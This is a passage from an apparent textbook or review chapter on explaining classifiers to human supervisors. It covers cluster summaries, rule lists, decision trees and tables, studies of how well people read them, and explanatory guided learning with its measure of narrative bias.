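A red group that the classifier has found makes its cluster red only if the cluster contains at most three blue points besides the four red ones. There are about 150 clusters of that size. With that many clusters, the summary could show all six red groups, which a rule list does with six rules and a default. The supervisor would have to read 150 rows, but would see perhaps 11 direct examples of mistakes, which the rule list doesn't offer. Few people would read that many rows carefully, so a designer might show the rows one region at a time.

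Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe clustering as a primitive way to explain a neural network. The number of clusters controls how simple the explanation is, and anyone can test it by checking how well the clusters predict the network's answers. But clustering doesn't identify what inside the network causes those answers, and outliers may make the explanation less reliable on new cases.

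### One prototype or several

A single central case can misrepresent a varied cluster. Davidson, Livanos and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Clustering via Exemplars*, give the example of photographs of Jacques Chirac, who looked very different as prime minister in his forties than as president after sixty. The researchers show several exemplars per cluster, chosen so that every case lies within a set distance of one of them. A smaller distance requires more exemplars but keeps the clusters more compact.

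Finding the smallest set of exemplars is NP-hard even for points on a plane. A simple alternative is to keep adding the case that covers the most cases not yet covered. For a fixed number of exemplars, this method covers at least 63% as many cases as the best possible set. The cases left without an exemplar may be anomalies, so the designer can list them separately for the supervisor to check.

Exemplars are also useful when nobody can put the features into words. Davidson and colleagues point out that the dimensions of an embedding mean nothing to a person, so a description such as "dimension 212 is above 0.4" would be useless.

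### Putting clusters into words

When the features are meaningful, the designer can describe the clusters with a decision tree. Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, developed an algorithm for this called Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM):

1. Cluster the cases with any method that gives each cluster a centre.
2. List the questions of the form "is this feature at most t?" that leave at least one centre on each side.
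3. Choose the question that separates the fewest cases from their own centres. Each separated case is a mistake.
4. Set the mistakes aside and repeat on each side, until every leaf contains one centre.

The tree has one leaf per cluster, so with ten clusters a description needs at most nine conditions. The descriptions are exact because the tree redefines the clusters, moving any case that lands in a leaf with another cluster's centre into that cluster. This makes the clusters less compact, and researchers call the resulting increase in total distance the price of explainability.

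Dasgupta and colleagues proved a limit on this increase. If distance is the sum of the differences on each feature, the total is at most 2H + 1 times the original, where H is the depth of the tree. For ten clusters and the deepest possible tree, that is 19 times. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) lowers the limit by choosing thresholds at random and keeping those that separate at least two centres. The total is then, on average, at most 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1)) times the original, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is about 3.8 times. These limits are for the worst possible data, so a designer should measure the actual increase.

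An ordinary tree-learning program can do much worse. In an example by Dasgupta and colleagues, one cluster of 500 points lies on the left and another on the right. A third cluster has two points, both very far above the others, one on each side. An ordinary program first separates left from right because that sorts the most points correctly, but this also splits the distant pair. With only three leaves, at least one of the pair must then share a leaf with a large cluster, and the total distance grows without limit as the pair moves further away. IMM avoids this by cutting off the pair first. This matters to a supervisor because mistakes are likely in small, unusual groups.

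Researchers have disagreed about whether CART, the standard tree algorithm from the previous section, describes clusters poorly outside constructed examples. Early small-scale tests suggested that it did well, but *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) ran larger tests and found that it performed poorly on real data. Their method links all cases in the same cluster to each other and looks for thresholds that cut few of these links relative to the size of the two sides. It doesn't need cluster centres, so it can describe clusters of any shape. It can also grow more leaves than clusters, which fits the clusters better but makes the descriptions longer.

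A designer who wants to keep the original clusters can accept an approximate description instead. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2025) measures a tree's quality as the share of cases it puts in the same cluster as the original method. This is fidelity to the clustering instead of to a classifier. The paper also extends IMM to clusterings that leave some cases undecided between clusters. The designer sets how serious a mistake it is to describe a case as "A or B" when it belongs to A.

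*Cluster-Explorer*, a program by Ofek and Somech (2024), in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, searches for a separate description of each cluster. It divides numerical features into intervals in several ways and adds negative conditions, such as "not a husband". It then finds short combinations of conditions that many members of the cluster satisfy, and scores them on three measures:

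- Coverage is the share of the cluster's members that fit the description.
- Separation error is the share of cases fitting the description that belong to other clusters.
- Conciseness is one divided by the number of conditions.

Ofek and Somech illustrate this with census data on adults and their incomes. One cluster has 373 people. The description "aged 16 to 48, education level 4 to 13, not a husband" fits 370 of them, so its coverage is 99%. It also fits 20 people from other clusters, so its separation error is 20 out of 390, or 5%. A shorter description, "aged 16 to 35, education level 4 to 13", has 95% coverage and 4% error. The program keeps both, because the first has better coverage and the second is shorter and has a lower error. It discards a third description that has the same error as the second but is longer and covers fewer members.

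The two surviving descriptions could give a supervisor different ideas of the same cluster. One suggests that it includes people in their forties, and the other that it stops at 35. Showing the cluster's actual age range would help.

Across 98 clusterings, *Cluster-Explorer* averaged 0.84 on the three measures, with separation error reversed so that higher is better. Rules taken from a random forest scored 0.72, and paths from a simple decision tree scored 0.58. *Cluster-Explorer* searches for descriptions that do well on these same measures, so some advantage is unsurprising. Its descriptions get worse as the number of clusters grows, and it scored 0.59 on simulated data with 70 clusters.

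Ofek and Somech also asked 12 people with a background in computer science to rate cluster descriptions from 1 to 7. *Cluster-Explorer*'s rules averaged 5.92, and the other two kinds of rules averaged 3.71 and 3.42. A prototype shown alone, the real case nearest the cluster's average, scored 1.7. This suggests a prototype needs a description beside it, at least for tables with many columns. But the raters saw coverage and error figures only for the rules, and they rated the descriptions without using them for a task.

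To summarize a cluster of texts, a designer can give a language model examples from inside and outside the cluster and ask for a phrase that fits only those inside, such as "complaints about late deliveries". The phrase needs the same checks as a mined rule. The designer can have people or another model apply it to new texts, then calculate its coverage and separation error.

Eyuboglu and colleagues name groups of images by choosing from thousands of candidate phrases. They use CLIP, a model that gives images and text comparable embeddings. They average the embeddings of the images in the group, subtract the average for the group's most common class, and choose the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. Subtracting the class average removes what the group shares with the rest of its class, so a group of birds on water gets a name that mentions water. The top phrase was the correct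 name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the type of weakness, and the correct name was among the top ten in 49% to 57%. An automatic name is therefore better treated as a suggestion to check against the images.

### How a described cluster resembles a rule

Once a cluster has a class and a description, it can be read as a rule. For example, "Salary above 50,000, age above 24: approve" could be a row in a cluster summary or a line in a decision set. If the designer uses IMM, the whole summary is a decision tree with one leaf per cluster.

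Clusters differ from rules and decision trees in how the designer chose the boundaries, and the label penalty w adjusts the size of that difference. When w is 0, the boundaries depend only on similarity, and as w grows they follow the classifier's answers more closely. Designers can also mix the formats by adding a prototype to each leaf of a surrogate tree. A study that compares "rules" with "clusters" may therefore be comparing different boundaries, or summaries with and without examples.

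Coverage and separation error measure only how well a description fits its cluster. A description can score perfectly on both even if the classifier gives the cluster's members different answers. The designer should therefore also report how often the classifier gives the majority answer in each cluster and, where correct labels exist, how often it is wrong.

### Clustering by similarity and errors

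If the designer has enough correctly labelled cases that the classifier wasn't trained on, the clustering can take the classifier's mistakes into account. The aim is to find slices, which are groups of similar cases on which the classifier does worse than average.

DOMINO, the program by Eyuboglu and colleagues, assumes that every case belongs to one hidden slice. Each slice has its own typical region of the embedding, its own mix of correct labels and its own mix of predictions. The program scores how well a slice fits a case by multiplying four terms:

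P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(correct label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ

It adds these scores over all slices for each case and adjusts the slices until they fit the data as well as possible. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to similarity.

In the running example, a high γ keeps missed red points together instead of losing them in blue clusters. Suppose an ordinary blue slice covers a tenth of the plane, and another slice covers the whole plane but contains only missed red points. For a missed red point, the ordinary slice fits the location about ten times better. But only about 7% of the ordinary slice's points are truly red, so the slice of missed points fits the correct label about 14 times better. With γ at 1, these advantages roughly cancel. With γ at 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the advantage on the label becomes 14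 to the power of 10, or more than a hundred billion. A high γ also risks grouping mistakes that have nothing else in common.

DOMINO starts each slice with cases that mostly share one outcome, such as red points classified as blue, so the final slices tend to contain one type of mistake. It fits 25 slices and shows those where the predictions differ most from the correct labels.

PLANESPOT, which Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, introduced, is closer to the label-as-feature construction. It examines one true class at a time and works in four steps:

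1. Reduce the classifier's internal features for each image to a position on a two-dimensional map.
2. Add the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third column, multiplied by a weight.
3. Cluster the three columns, choosing the number of clusters with a standard formula that rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters.
4. Rank the clusters by their error rate times their number of errors.

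When there are only two other columns, they are much less likely to outweigh the confidence column. The ranking favours large clusters with many errors over small clusters with a high error rate. A cluster with 30 errors in 100 cases scores 9, and one with 8 errors in 10 scores 6.4.

Clustering one true class at a time also removes the dilution in the running example. If all 1,041 points are split into ten clusters, a cluster of about 104 points contains seven or eight missed red points. Splitting only the 100 truly red points into ten clusters would put the same number of missed points in a cluster of about 10. But the designer must know which points are truly red, and only five points had labels at the start of the experiment by Popordanoska and colleagues.

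Plumb and colleagues tested such methods on classifiers they had trained to fail on certain kinds of image. On simple artificial images, PLANESPOT found 88% of these blind spots on average and DOMINO found 64%. On photographs the figures were 48% and 38%, even though the test required a less exact match. Both programs did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, and a common failure was merging several into one cluster. The results also depended on the programs' settings, which a designer can't easily tune without already knowing the blind spots.

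Error-aware clusters can exaggerate a weakness because the program selects cases that the classifier got wrong. Plumb and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly labels 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a program collects the other 10% into one cluster, the classifier seems to fail on all such pictures. In a study with 15 people, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (*Where Does My Model Underperform?*, 2023) confirmed that a slice whose images clearly match a description need not reveal a real weakness. Before showing a slice to a supervisor, the designer should therefore measure the classifier's accuracy on new cases that fit the description, including those it gets right.

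## How well people read rules, trees and clusters

A summary can match its classifier closely and still mislead a supervisor who misreads it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested how well 340 people could use two kinds of surrogate for a neural network: a decision tree two or three questions deep, and a set of linear weights. To use the weights, the reader multiplies each attribute of a case by its weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total gives the class. The networks classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, or wines as high or low in quality, from six attributes.

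Each participant made 40 predictions of the network's answer and saw the real answer after each one. They could see the surrogate for some cases and had to work from memory for others. People who had the tree predicted correctly this often:

| | Mushrooms | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Tree on screen | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| Tree hidden | 63.9% | 63.9% |

The researchers selected the cases so that the network gave each answer half the time, and the surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of them. Guessing would therefore score 50%, and following the surrogate perfectly would score 90%. When participants could see the tree, their scores were 72% of the way from 50% to 90% on mushrooms and 62% of the way on wine. When the tree was hidden, their scores were 35% of the way on both.

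The lower row covers the same participants, who had already studied the tree on other cases, so it isn't a baseline for people who never had an explanation. The drop of 11 to 15 points mainly measures how much of the tree they couldn't recall. A supervisor who saw the tree in a training session last month faces this loss unless they keep it open while working.

People who had weights did about equally well with the weights on screen or hidden. On wine, they scored 72.3% from memory, compared with 63.9% for people who had the tree. On mushrooms, the weights were not much help even on screen, where people scored 65.6% with them, compared with 78.7% with the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree did better on mushrooms because the patterns in that data are less linear and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree. Within each format, the larger surrogate made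 no significant difference, but even the larger tree required at most three questions per case.

These scores come only from people who passed a short test of whether they could follow the format. Another 300 recruits, nearly half of those who took the test, failed it and did not take part. Supervisors with no training in reading trees may do worse.

### How people work through a tree

Before the main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while they used the surrogates. With a tree, the students started at the top and compared one attribute with one threshold at a time until they reached an answer. When the tree was hidden, they tried to do the same by recalling each attribute, its threshold and the branch that followed. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72.

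A single mistake of this kind can change the reader's answer. In the loan tree from the first section, an applicant who earns more than 50,000 must be over 24 to get the loan. A reader who remembers the other age threshold, 45, will wrongly predict that the classifier refuses a 30-year-old who earns 60,000.

Some students with weights did rough arithmetic, usually on the few attributes with the largest effects. Others ignored the numbers and remembered only the direction of each attribute's effect, for example that more alcohol made "Type 2" more likely. They adjusted these impressions as they saw the network's real answers. Such impressions take much less memory than a tree, which may be why hiding the weights did so little harm.

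Participants in the main experiment also did counterfactual simulation, in which they changed one attribute of a case to flip the network's answer. This was harder than prediction. On wine, people with trees succeeded 26.8% of the time and people with weights 43.6%. On mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly.

The students' comments help to explain the difficulty. Some changed the attribute in the tree's top question, and others changed the one in the last question on the case's path. Neither method is reliable, as the loan tree shows:

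- A shop manager aged 41 who earns 38,000 is refused. Raising the salary above 50,000, the top question, leads to approval. Raising the age above 45, the last question on the path, leads only to a further question about whether the applicant is a consultant, and then to another refusal.
- A trainee aged 22 who earns 24,000 is also refused. Raising the salary now leads to the question about being over 24, and to refusal again. No single change to this applicant works.

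Students also repeated a change they had used on an earlier case, whether or not it suited the new one. To estimate how common this was in the main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of a reader with limited memory and a preference for saving time, and fitted it to participants' answers. In this model, people with trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of attempts. This figure is inferred rather than observed, and the model matched human success rates less closely for changing cases (a correlation of 0.72) than for predicting answers (0.91).

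Some of the failures may be due to the surrogate tree rather than the reader. An attempt counted as a success only if it changed the neural network's prediction, and people with trees tended to make small changes. Suppose the tree has a salary threshold of 50,000, but the network's prediction changes at 53,000. A reader who raises a salary to 50,500 has used the tree correctly and still fails. The tree can still have 90% fidelity, because few real applicants may earn between 50,000 and 53,000. In the simulations, changes that went further past the threshold succeeded more often.

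A loan officer does this task when telling a refused applicant what would have to change. If the officer gets the answer from a surrogate, they should check it by using software to run the classifier on the changed application, which takes only a moment.

### Lists, sets, trees and tables

Rules can be harder to read in a list than in a tree. Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two surrogates for the same diabetes classifier, a tree with 31 nodes and a rule list. The students answered five questions about each, such as which patients a stop-smoking programme should target. They did better overall with the tree, although it was much larger.

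The clearest difference came from a question about the order of the rules. Students had to work out that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% succeeded, compared with 91% on the matching question about the tree. These students could all program, so they were familiar with the list's if-then-else layout.

Bastani and colleagues also checked whether the right answer according to each surrogate was true of the classifier. On the four questions they could check, the tree's answers were true for all four and the list's for three, so a student who read the list perfectly would have learned something false about the classifier.

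Decision sets avoid the problem of order, because each rule holds by itself. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier experiment in which 47 students on a data-mining course each saw either a decision set or a rule list for diagnosing six diseases. The students wrote descriptions of the patients who had a particular disease according to the rules, and judged whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a diagnosis.

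| | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions of a disease | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

Students who had the list often forgot that a rule applies only when no earlier rule applies. Some wrote, in effect, that a patient without lung cancer probably had depression, because the depression rule came after the lung cancer rule. Students in both groups sometimes described one rule for a disease and overlooked the others.

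The gap is very large for descriptions and moderate for true-or-false questions, which fits how a list works. To describe everyone in a class, a reader must combine each of the class's rules with the condition that no rule above it applies. To classify one complete case, the reader only has to go down the list and stop at the first rule that applies. A supervisor who mostly looks up single cases may therefore find a list usable, but one who wants to know whom the classifier refuses, and why, will probably do better with a set or a tree.

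The experiment also favoured the decision set in ways unrelated to rule order. The two summaries came from different learning programs, and the list had no rules for two rare blood cancers. The program that built the set also kept overlap between its rules low. Siala and colleagues found that rules often conflict in decision sets from another widely used program. A reader who meets two rules with different answers may lose much of the decision set's advantage.

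There is less evidence comparing trees with decision sets. Bastani and colleagues made this comparison with the same students, using surrogates for a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. The students scored at least as well with the 15-node tree as with the decision set, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison used only three questions.

Another option is a decision table, which arranges the conditions in columns. The loan tree's five paths become five rows:

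| Salary | Age | Consultant? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50,000 | Above 24 | Either | Approve |
| Above 50,000 | 24 or less | Either | Refuse |
| 50,000 or less | Above 45 | Yes | Approve |
| 50,000 or less | Above 45 | No | Refuse |
| 50,000 or less | 45 or less | Either | Refuse |

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared decision tables with binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, which combine several features in one formula. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, and found them the easiest to use. One likely reason is that each attribute has its own column, so readers can scan for the relevant row.

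Tables aren't always the better choice. Lage and colleagues mention a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables for games, whereas the 2011 experiment was about credit scoring. Tables also become unwieldy with many attributes, because each attribute adds a column even if it matters in only a few rows. For a small surrogate tree, though, a designer can produce the table automatically and offer both.

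### Length, new terms and layout

Two summaries in the same format can differ greatly in how hard they are to read. Lage and colleagues studied which features of a decision set make it difficult. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed practice questions and met their other criteria. The participants used rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, which let them change one feature at a time.

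The participants did three tasks. In simulation, they used the rules to choose an answer. In verification, they checked whether a suggested answer fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether a given change to the case would make the suggested answer right or wrong. This last task differs from the one in the wine and mushroom experiment, where people had to find a change themselves.

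The estimated effects on the time people took to answer correctly were as follows:

| Change to the decision set | Extra time, meals | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Giving new concepts a name and a separate definition | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
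| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. In the loan example, a designer might define "senior consultant" as a consultant over 45 and use that name in the rules. This shortens the rules, but the participants were slower when concepts had names than when each rule listed the conditions. They may have lost time moving between the rule and the definition. The names were also unfamiliar, and Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiarity matters. A doctor may well read "hypertension" faster than the blood pressure limits that define it.

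Any harm from repeating conditions was too small to distinguish from zero. This is somewhat reassuring for designers of trees, since every path in a tree repeats the conditions near the top. Extra lines and longer conclusions had statistically clear effects in only one of the two settings, but the effects were in the same direction in both.

None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, but long explanations may still be harmful. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and excluded people who couldn't do the practice questions. In pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply when participants had to answer quickly or within a time limit. A supervisor who has to check 200 cases in a morning works in conditions closer to those of the pilot studies.

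The longest decision set in the experiment had ten lines, not counting definitions. The sets that Siala and colleagues generated from real data averaged 175 rules. At one second per extra line, the additional 165 rules would add nearly three minutes to every question if people kept reading at the same rate and didn't give up.

Counterfactual questions generally took people the longest, often 15 to 20 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people made more mistakes on them. Verification questions also took longer than simulation questions in every experiment, although checking an answer might seem easier than producing one. People may work out their own answer first and then compare. Practice could also explain some of this difference, because participants always saw a verification question before the matching simulation question.

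In pilot studies by Lage and colleagues, layout affected both speed and accuracy. They compared rules with paragraphs of prose, tried different colours, and placed conditions before or after the conclusion. They kept the version with the best accuracy and ratings, which showed the decision set as separate lines, with conditions in blue and conclusions in orange. They don't give figures for each change, so it's unclear which ones mattered most. If a study compares a carefully designed tree with a plain list of rules, any difference in results could easily come from the design rather than the format.

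Software can also trace a case through a decision tree for the user. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* describes a tool for operating heart-lung machines that colours the path the current case takes. This spares users the threshold comparisons that the wine and mushroom participants had to make. However, it turns the tree into a local explanation, and a user who follows only the coloured path may learn little about the other branches.

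### Explanations that are partly wrong

The experiment on wine and mushrooms kept fidelity at 90%, so it doesn't show how people cope with a less faithful surrogate. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the accuracy of explanations, though for a different format. They showed 200 people graphs of a value changing over time and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label each graph A or B. The answer depended on one short stretch of the graph, which contained an added peak for A or an added valley for B. The rest of the graph had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a highlight to know where to look.

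For some participants, the highlight covered the right stretch. For others, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the right stretch. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the answer for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Overlap of the highlight | Participants | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
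|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

With 70% overlap, people did little better than guessing, and reducing the overlap to 55% made no meaningful difference. They did 6.6 percentage points worse with 85% overlap than with 100%, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2, so it's unclear whether 85% is actually worse.

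With perfect highlights, some people predicted very well and others stayed near 50%, a split that the averages don't show. As the highlights got worse, fewer people scored high, and with 70% or 55% overlap nobody scored above 75%. So errors in the highlights mostly affected people who would otherwise have worked out the rule. Even with perfect highlights, only 14 of 51 people described the right pattern, and some who predicted well described a wrong one. The bicycle-rental study by Kruschel and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting well and knowing how a model works.

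These percentages don't translate into minimum levels of fidelity for a tree or rule list, because the errors are distributed differently. Baer and colleagues moved the highlight, which made every explanation slightly wrong, whereas a surrogate tree with 85% fidelity matches the classifier's answer in 85% of cases and gives a different answer in the rest. If its errors all fall in one branch, readers may understand the other branches perfectly. The experiment does show that a small gain in a technical score need not improve people's understanding, so a designer who raises fidelity from 92% to 95% by doubling the number of rules may well make the summary less useful.

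### Preferences and understanding

Asking people which format they like is much easier than testing what they understand, but the two can give different results. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians diagnosed lung diseases with help from a conversational AI system that explained its decisions in several formats. The clinicians rated decision trees as requiring the least mental effort and flowcharts the most. They trusted highlighted text most, and it was also the most popular format, although only 36% chose it. Format had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the diagnoses, but a study of 22 people could easily miss a modest effect.

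Even within this small group, the format that took the least effort was therefore neither the most trusted nor the most popular. Flowcharts also did badly while trees did well, even though the two look alike and can contain the same questions, which is further evidence that the details of presentation matter.

The users of the heart-lung machine tool also preferred trees, in their case over explanations based on probabilities or counterfactuals. The tool's designers adopted trees for that reason, but they acknowledge that the preference doesn't show that trees improve understanding or clinical performance.

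People's preferences are sometimes a reasonable guide to how well they can use a format. Decision tables were both the most popular and the most effective format in the 2011 experiment. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, participants gave better ratings to the decision sets they could use faster. But these participants were online workers, who earn more per hour when they finish sooner. A hospital doctor may not have that reason to like quick tasks.

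Baer and colleagues found that people who rated an explanation highly were better at predicting the AI's answers only when the explanation's highlights were perfect. Supervisors usually have flawed explanations, since few surrogates match their classifier everywhere. This suggests that supervisors' satisfaction with an explanation is usually a poor guide to how well they understand the classifier.

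### Similar cases and clusters

Research on examples as explanations is mostly about single cases. For instance, a program might explain why a loan application was refused by showing a similar one that was also refused. The reader has to guess which similarities matter and learns nothing about other kinds of applications. A cluster summary covers all the inputs and gives a class and a description for each typical case, so findings about single examples apply to only part of it.

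*Evaluating XAI* compared rules with examples as explanations of a system's advice. According to one reader's notes, people given rules were better at identifying the factor that had decided a piece of advice, but neither rules nor examples enabled people to predict what the system would advise in new situations. The first result is to be expected, because a rule states the deciding factor outright. The second suggests that people don't easily build up a general picture from explanations of single answers, which is an argument for showing supervisors a global summary.

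Comparisons of this kind can also confuse the effect of the format with the effect of the program's quality. *Toward Harnessing User Feedback for Machine Learning* (Stumpf and colleagues, 2007) studied how 13 people responded when rules, keywords and similar messages were used to explain how programs had sorted 122 emails. The rules and the keywords came from different learning algorithms. If one algorithm sorted the emails better, people may have found its explanations more sensible because its answers were right more often, so any advantage for rules is hard to interpret. The participants also suggested corrections, which are a separate matter from how well they understood the explanations.

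People can predict a classifier's answer well from prototypes when each prototype clearly belongs to a single class. *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* tested image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with prototypes, which are parts of pictures they learned from. People saw these matches in 607 sets of explanations and predicted the classifier's answer. They were right between 85% and 96% of the time for four of the classifiers, but only 49% of the time for the fifth, ProtoPool. Its prototypes can belong to several classes at once, so people who recognise a match still can't tell which answer follows.

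These explanations also covered single answers. The program had already found the matching prototypes, whereas the reader of a cluster summary has to decide which cluster a new case belongs to. The ProtoPool result still points to a likely weakness of mixed clusters. If the classifier approves 55% of a cluster's cases and refuses 45%, even a very typical prototype is a poor guide to the classifier's answers.

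The closest evidence on clusters comes from the Bayesian Case Model, which Kim, Rudin and Shah introduced in 2014. The model groups cases into clusters and represents each cluster by a prototype and its most important features. Lage and colleagues report that people classified cases more accurately with such a representation than with one that used no examples. This result supports including prototypes, but it doesn't show that clusters are easier to use than a rule list or a tree.

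None of these experiments gave people both a full cluster summary and a tree or rule list for the same classifier. In Ofek and Somech's study, 12 people rated cluster descriptions but did not use them to predict anything.

Some cautious predictions are still possible. A reader can place a new case in a cluster by checking the descriptions or by judging which prototype it most resembles. Checking descriptions is the same work as reading rules, so long descriptions and unfamiliar terms should slow people down in much the same way. Judging resemblance is probably quicker, but people may not weigh the attributes as the clustering program did. For example, the 50-year-old consultant who earns 40,000 resembles the approved consultant in job and the refused shop manager in salary. Two readers could reasonably choose different clusters, whereas the tree would give both the same answer. Bin Rawshan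 and colleagues propose, as future work, extending their computer model of a reader to prototypes by having it recall examples and compare them with the new case.

Readability also can't make up for information that a summary leaves out. In the running example, a summary with ten clusters usually shows all of them as blue. It is very easy to read, but a person who learns it perfectly will always predict blue. They will score 50% on a test with equal numbers of points that the classifier labels red and blue, like the one in the experiment on wine and mushrooms. The list of six red rules takes more effort to read, but someone who gets only a third of the way from guessing to perfect reading will still score 67%.

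## Finding the classifier's mistakes from a summary

To find the classifier's mistakes, even a supervisor who reads a summary perfectly has to compare it with cases whose correct answers they know. Their impression of the classifier depends on who chooses those cases, and in active learning the machine chooses them. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, extended active learning so that the machine also shows its prediction and a local explanation for each case it asks about, and the supervisor can correct both.

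Teso and Kersting gave 17 students a questionnaire about a machine that was learning to sort tiny black-and-white images. The students saw three training sessions with the same five images, predictions and corrections, and only the explanations differed. The machine got the first three images wrong and the last two right. With no explanations, six students believed that the machine had learned the correct rule. Eleven believed it when the explanations settled on the correct rule, and two when they didn't. Explanations of a few cases can therefore greatly change people's opinion of a classifier, which is risky if those cases are unrepresentative.

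### Narrative bias

The classifier in the running example has found 6 of the 25 red groups. In active learning, the machine keeps asking about points at the edges of those groups, and after enough labels the classifier gets them right. The supervisor sees a series of correct answers with sensible explanations, while 76 red points elsewhere remain mislabelled. Popordanoska and colleagues call the resulting false impression narrative bias, and define it as:

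(average loss on the cases shown) − (expected loss over all inputs)

The loss can be, for example, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The first term uses the classifier as it was when the machine queried each case, and the second uses the final classifier. If the classifier looks better than it is, the first term is smaller than the second, so the result is negative.

In their experiments, however, Popordanoska and colleagues measured narrative bias as the F1 score on the cases shown minus the F1 score on separate test data. A higher F1 score is better, unlike a higher loss, so the sign is reversed and a positive number now means that the classifier looks better than it is. Suppose the machine shows ten red and ten blue points around the six known groups, and the classifier gets all of them right. The loss formula gives 0 − 76/1,041, or −0.07. For the F1 version, they average the scores of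 the two classes, 0.39 for red and 0.96 for blue, which gives 1 − 0.67, or +0.33. All figures below use the F1 version.

On their artificial data, the bias was +0.34 when the machine selected the cases it was least certain of, and +0.30 when it also favoured cases typical of the rest of the data. But on 11 of 15 public data sets, the bias of both methods was negative, so the cases shown made the classifier look worse than it was. This is to be expected when the machine selects cases that are difficult to classify. Overselling is a danger mainly when a classifier makes confident mistakes over large areas of the data, and a supervisor can't tell from the selected cases whether it does.

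Labelling some cases at random takes little effort and offers some protection. A random sample of 100 points from the running example would contain about seven of the missed red points, enough to show that red groups exist outside the known six. Popordanoska and colleagues argue that monitoring a classifier on separate labelled data wouldn't convey the same information as a global explanation. They are right about where the mistakes are, since a few random cases can't map them all, but a random sample is a more direct way to judge how good the classifier is overall.

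### Explanatory guided learning

Popordanoska and colleagues propose that the supervisor should choose the cases, with a summary as a guide. They call this explanatory guided learning. Each round has five steps:

1. Fit the classifier to the labelled examples collected so far.
2. Summarise it with rules, a tree or clusters.
3. Show the summary to the supervisor.
4. The supervisor supplies one or more cases that the summary gets wrong, with their correct labels.
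5. Add these cases to the training examples and start again, until the classifier is good enough or the budget for labels runs out.

The supervisor can scan the cases under each rule, along with their predicted classes, and point out a wrong prediction. Alternatively, the supervisor can find a rule that looks wrong and think of a counter-example. This can be faster, because there are far fewer rules than cases, but it requires more expertise.

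In the running example, the supervisor might see six red boxes on a blue background. If they know that red points occur all over the grid, they can supply a red point from one of the gaps. The classifier learns about a new group, the next summary shows seven boxes, and the supervisor moves on to another gap. If each example reveals one group, 19 examples would reveal every missing group.

An older method, guided learning, also has people search for examples of a rare class, but it doesn't show them what the classifier has already learned. In the simulations, it produced many red points from groups the classifier had already found. It also produced too few blue points around those groups, so the classifier began to label blue points as red.

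The summary may be wrong about a case that the classifier gets right. For example, the classifier approves 50-year-old consultants who earn 40,000, but the cluster summary in the first section suggests that it refuses them. A loan officer who objects and supplies such an applicant as an example of "approve" teaches the classifier very little. Software can catch this by running the classifier on the new example and telling the supervisor if the answer was already right.

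Global summaries also take more effort to read than single cases. Popordanoska and colleagues therefore suggest that the machine normally choose the cases and show a summary occasionally, on request, or when new labels have stopped changing the classifier. They also suggest starting with broad rules and letting the supervisor zoom in on suspicious regions. They haven't tested either idea.

### The theoretical guarantee

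Popordanoska and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an ideal teacher who sees only summaries can reduce the classifier's error to at most 2ρ. ρ (rho) is the largest share of inputs on which any classifier the machine might learn disagrees with its own summary. If every summary has at least 95% fidelity, ρ is at most 5% and the final error is at most 10%.

The argument compares the learned classifier h with the correct classifier h*, through their summaries g and g*. If L is the share of inputs on which two models disagree, then:

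L(h, h*) ≤ L(h, g) + L(g, g*) + L(g*, h*)

The teacher keeps supplying examples until g matches g*, so the middle term becomes zero. The other two terms are the disagreements between each classifier and its summary, and each is at most ρ.

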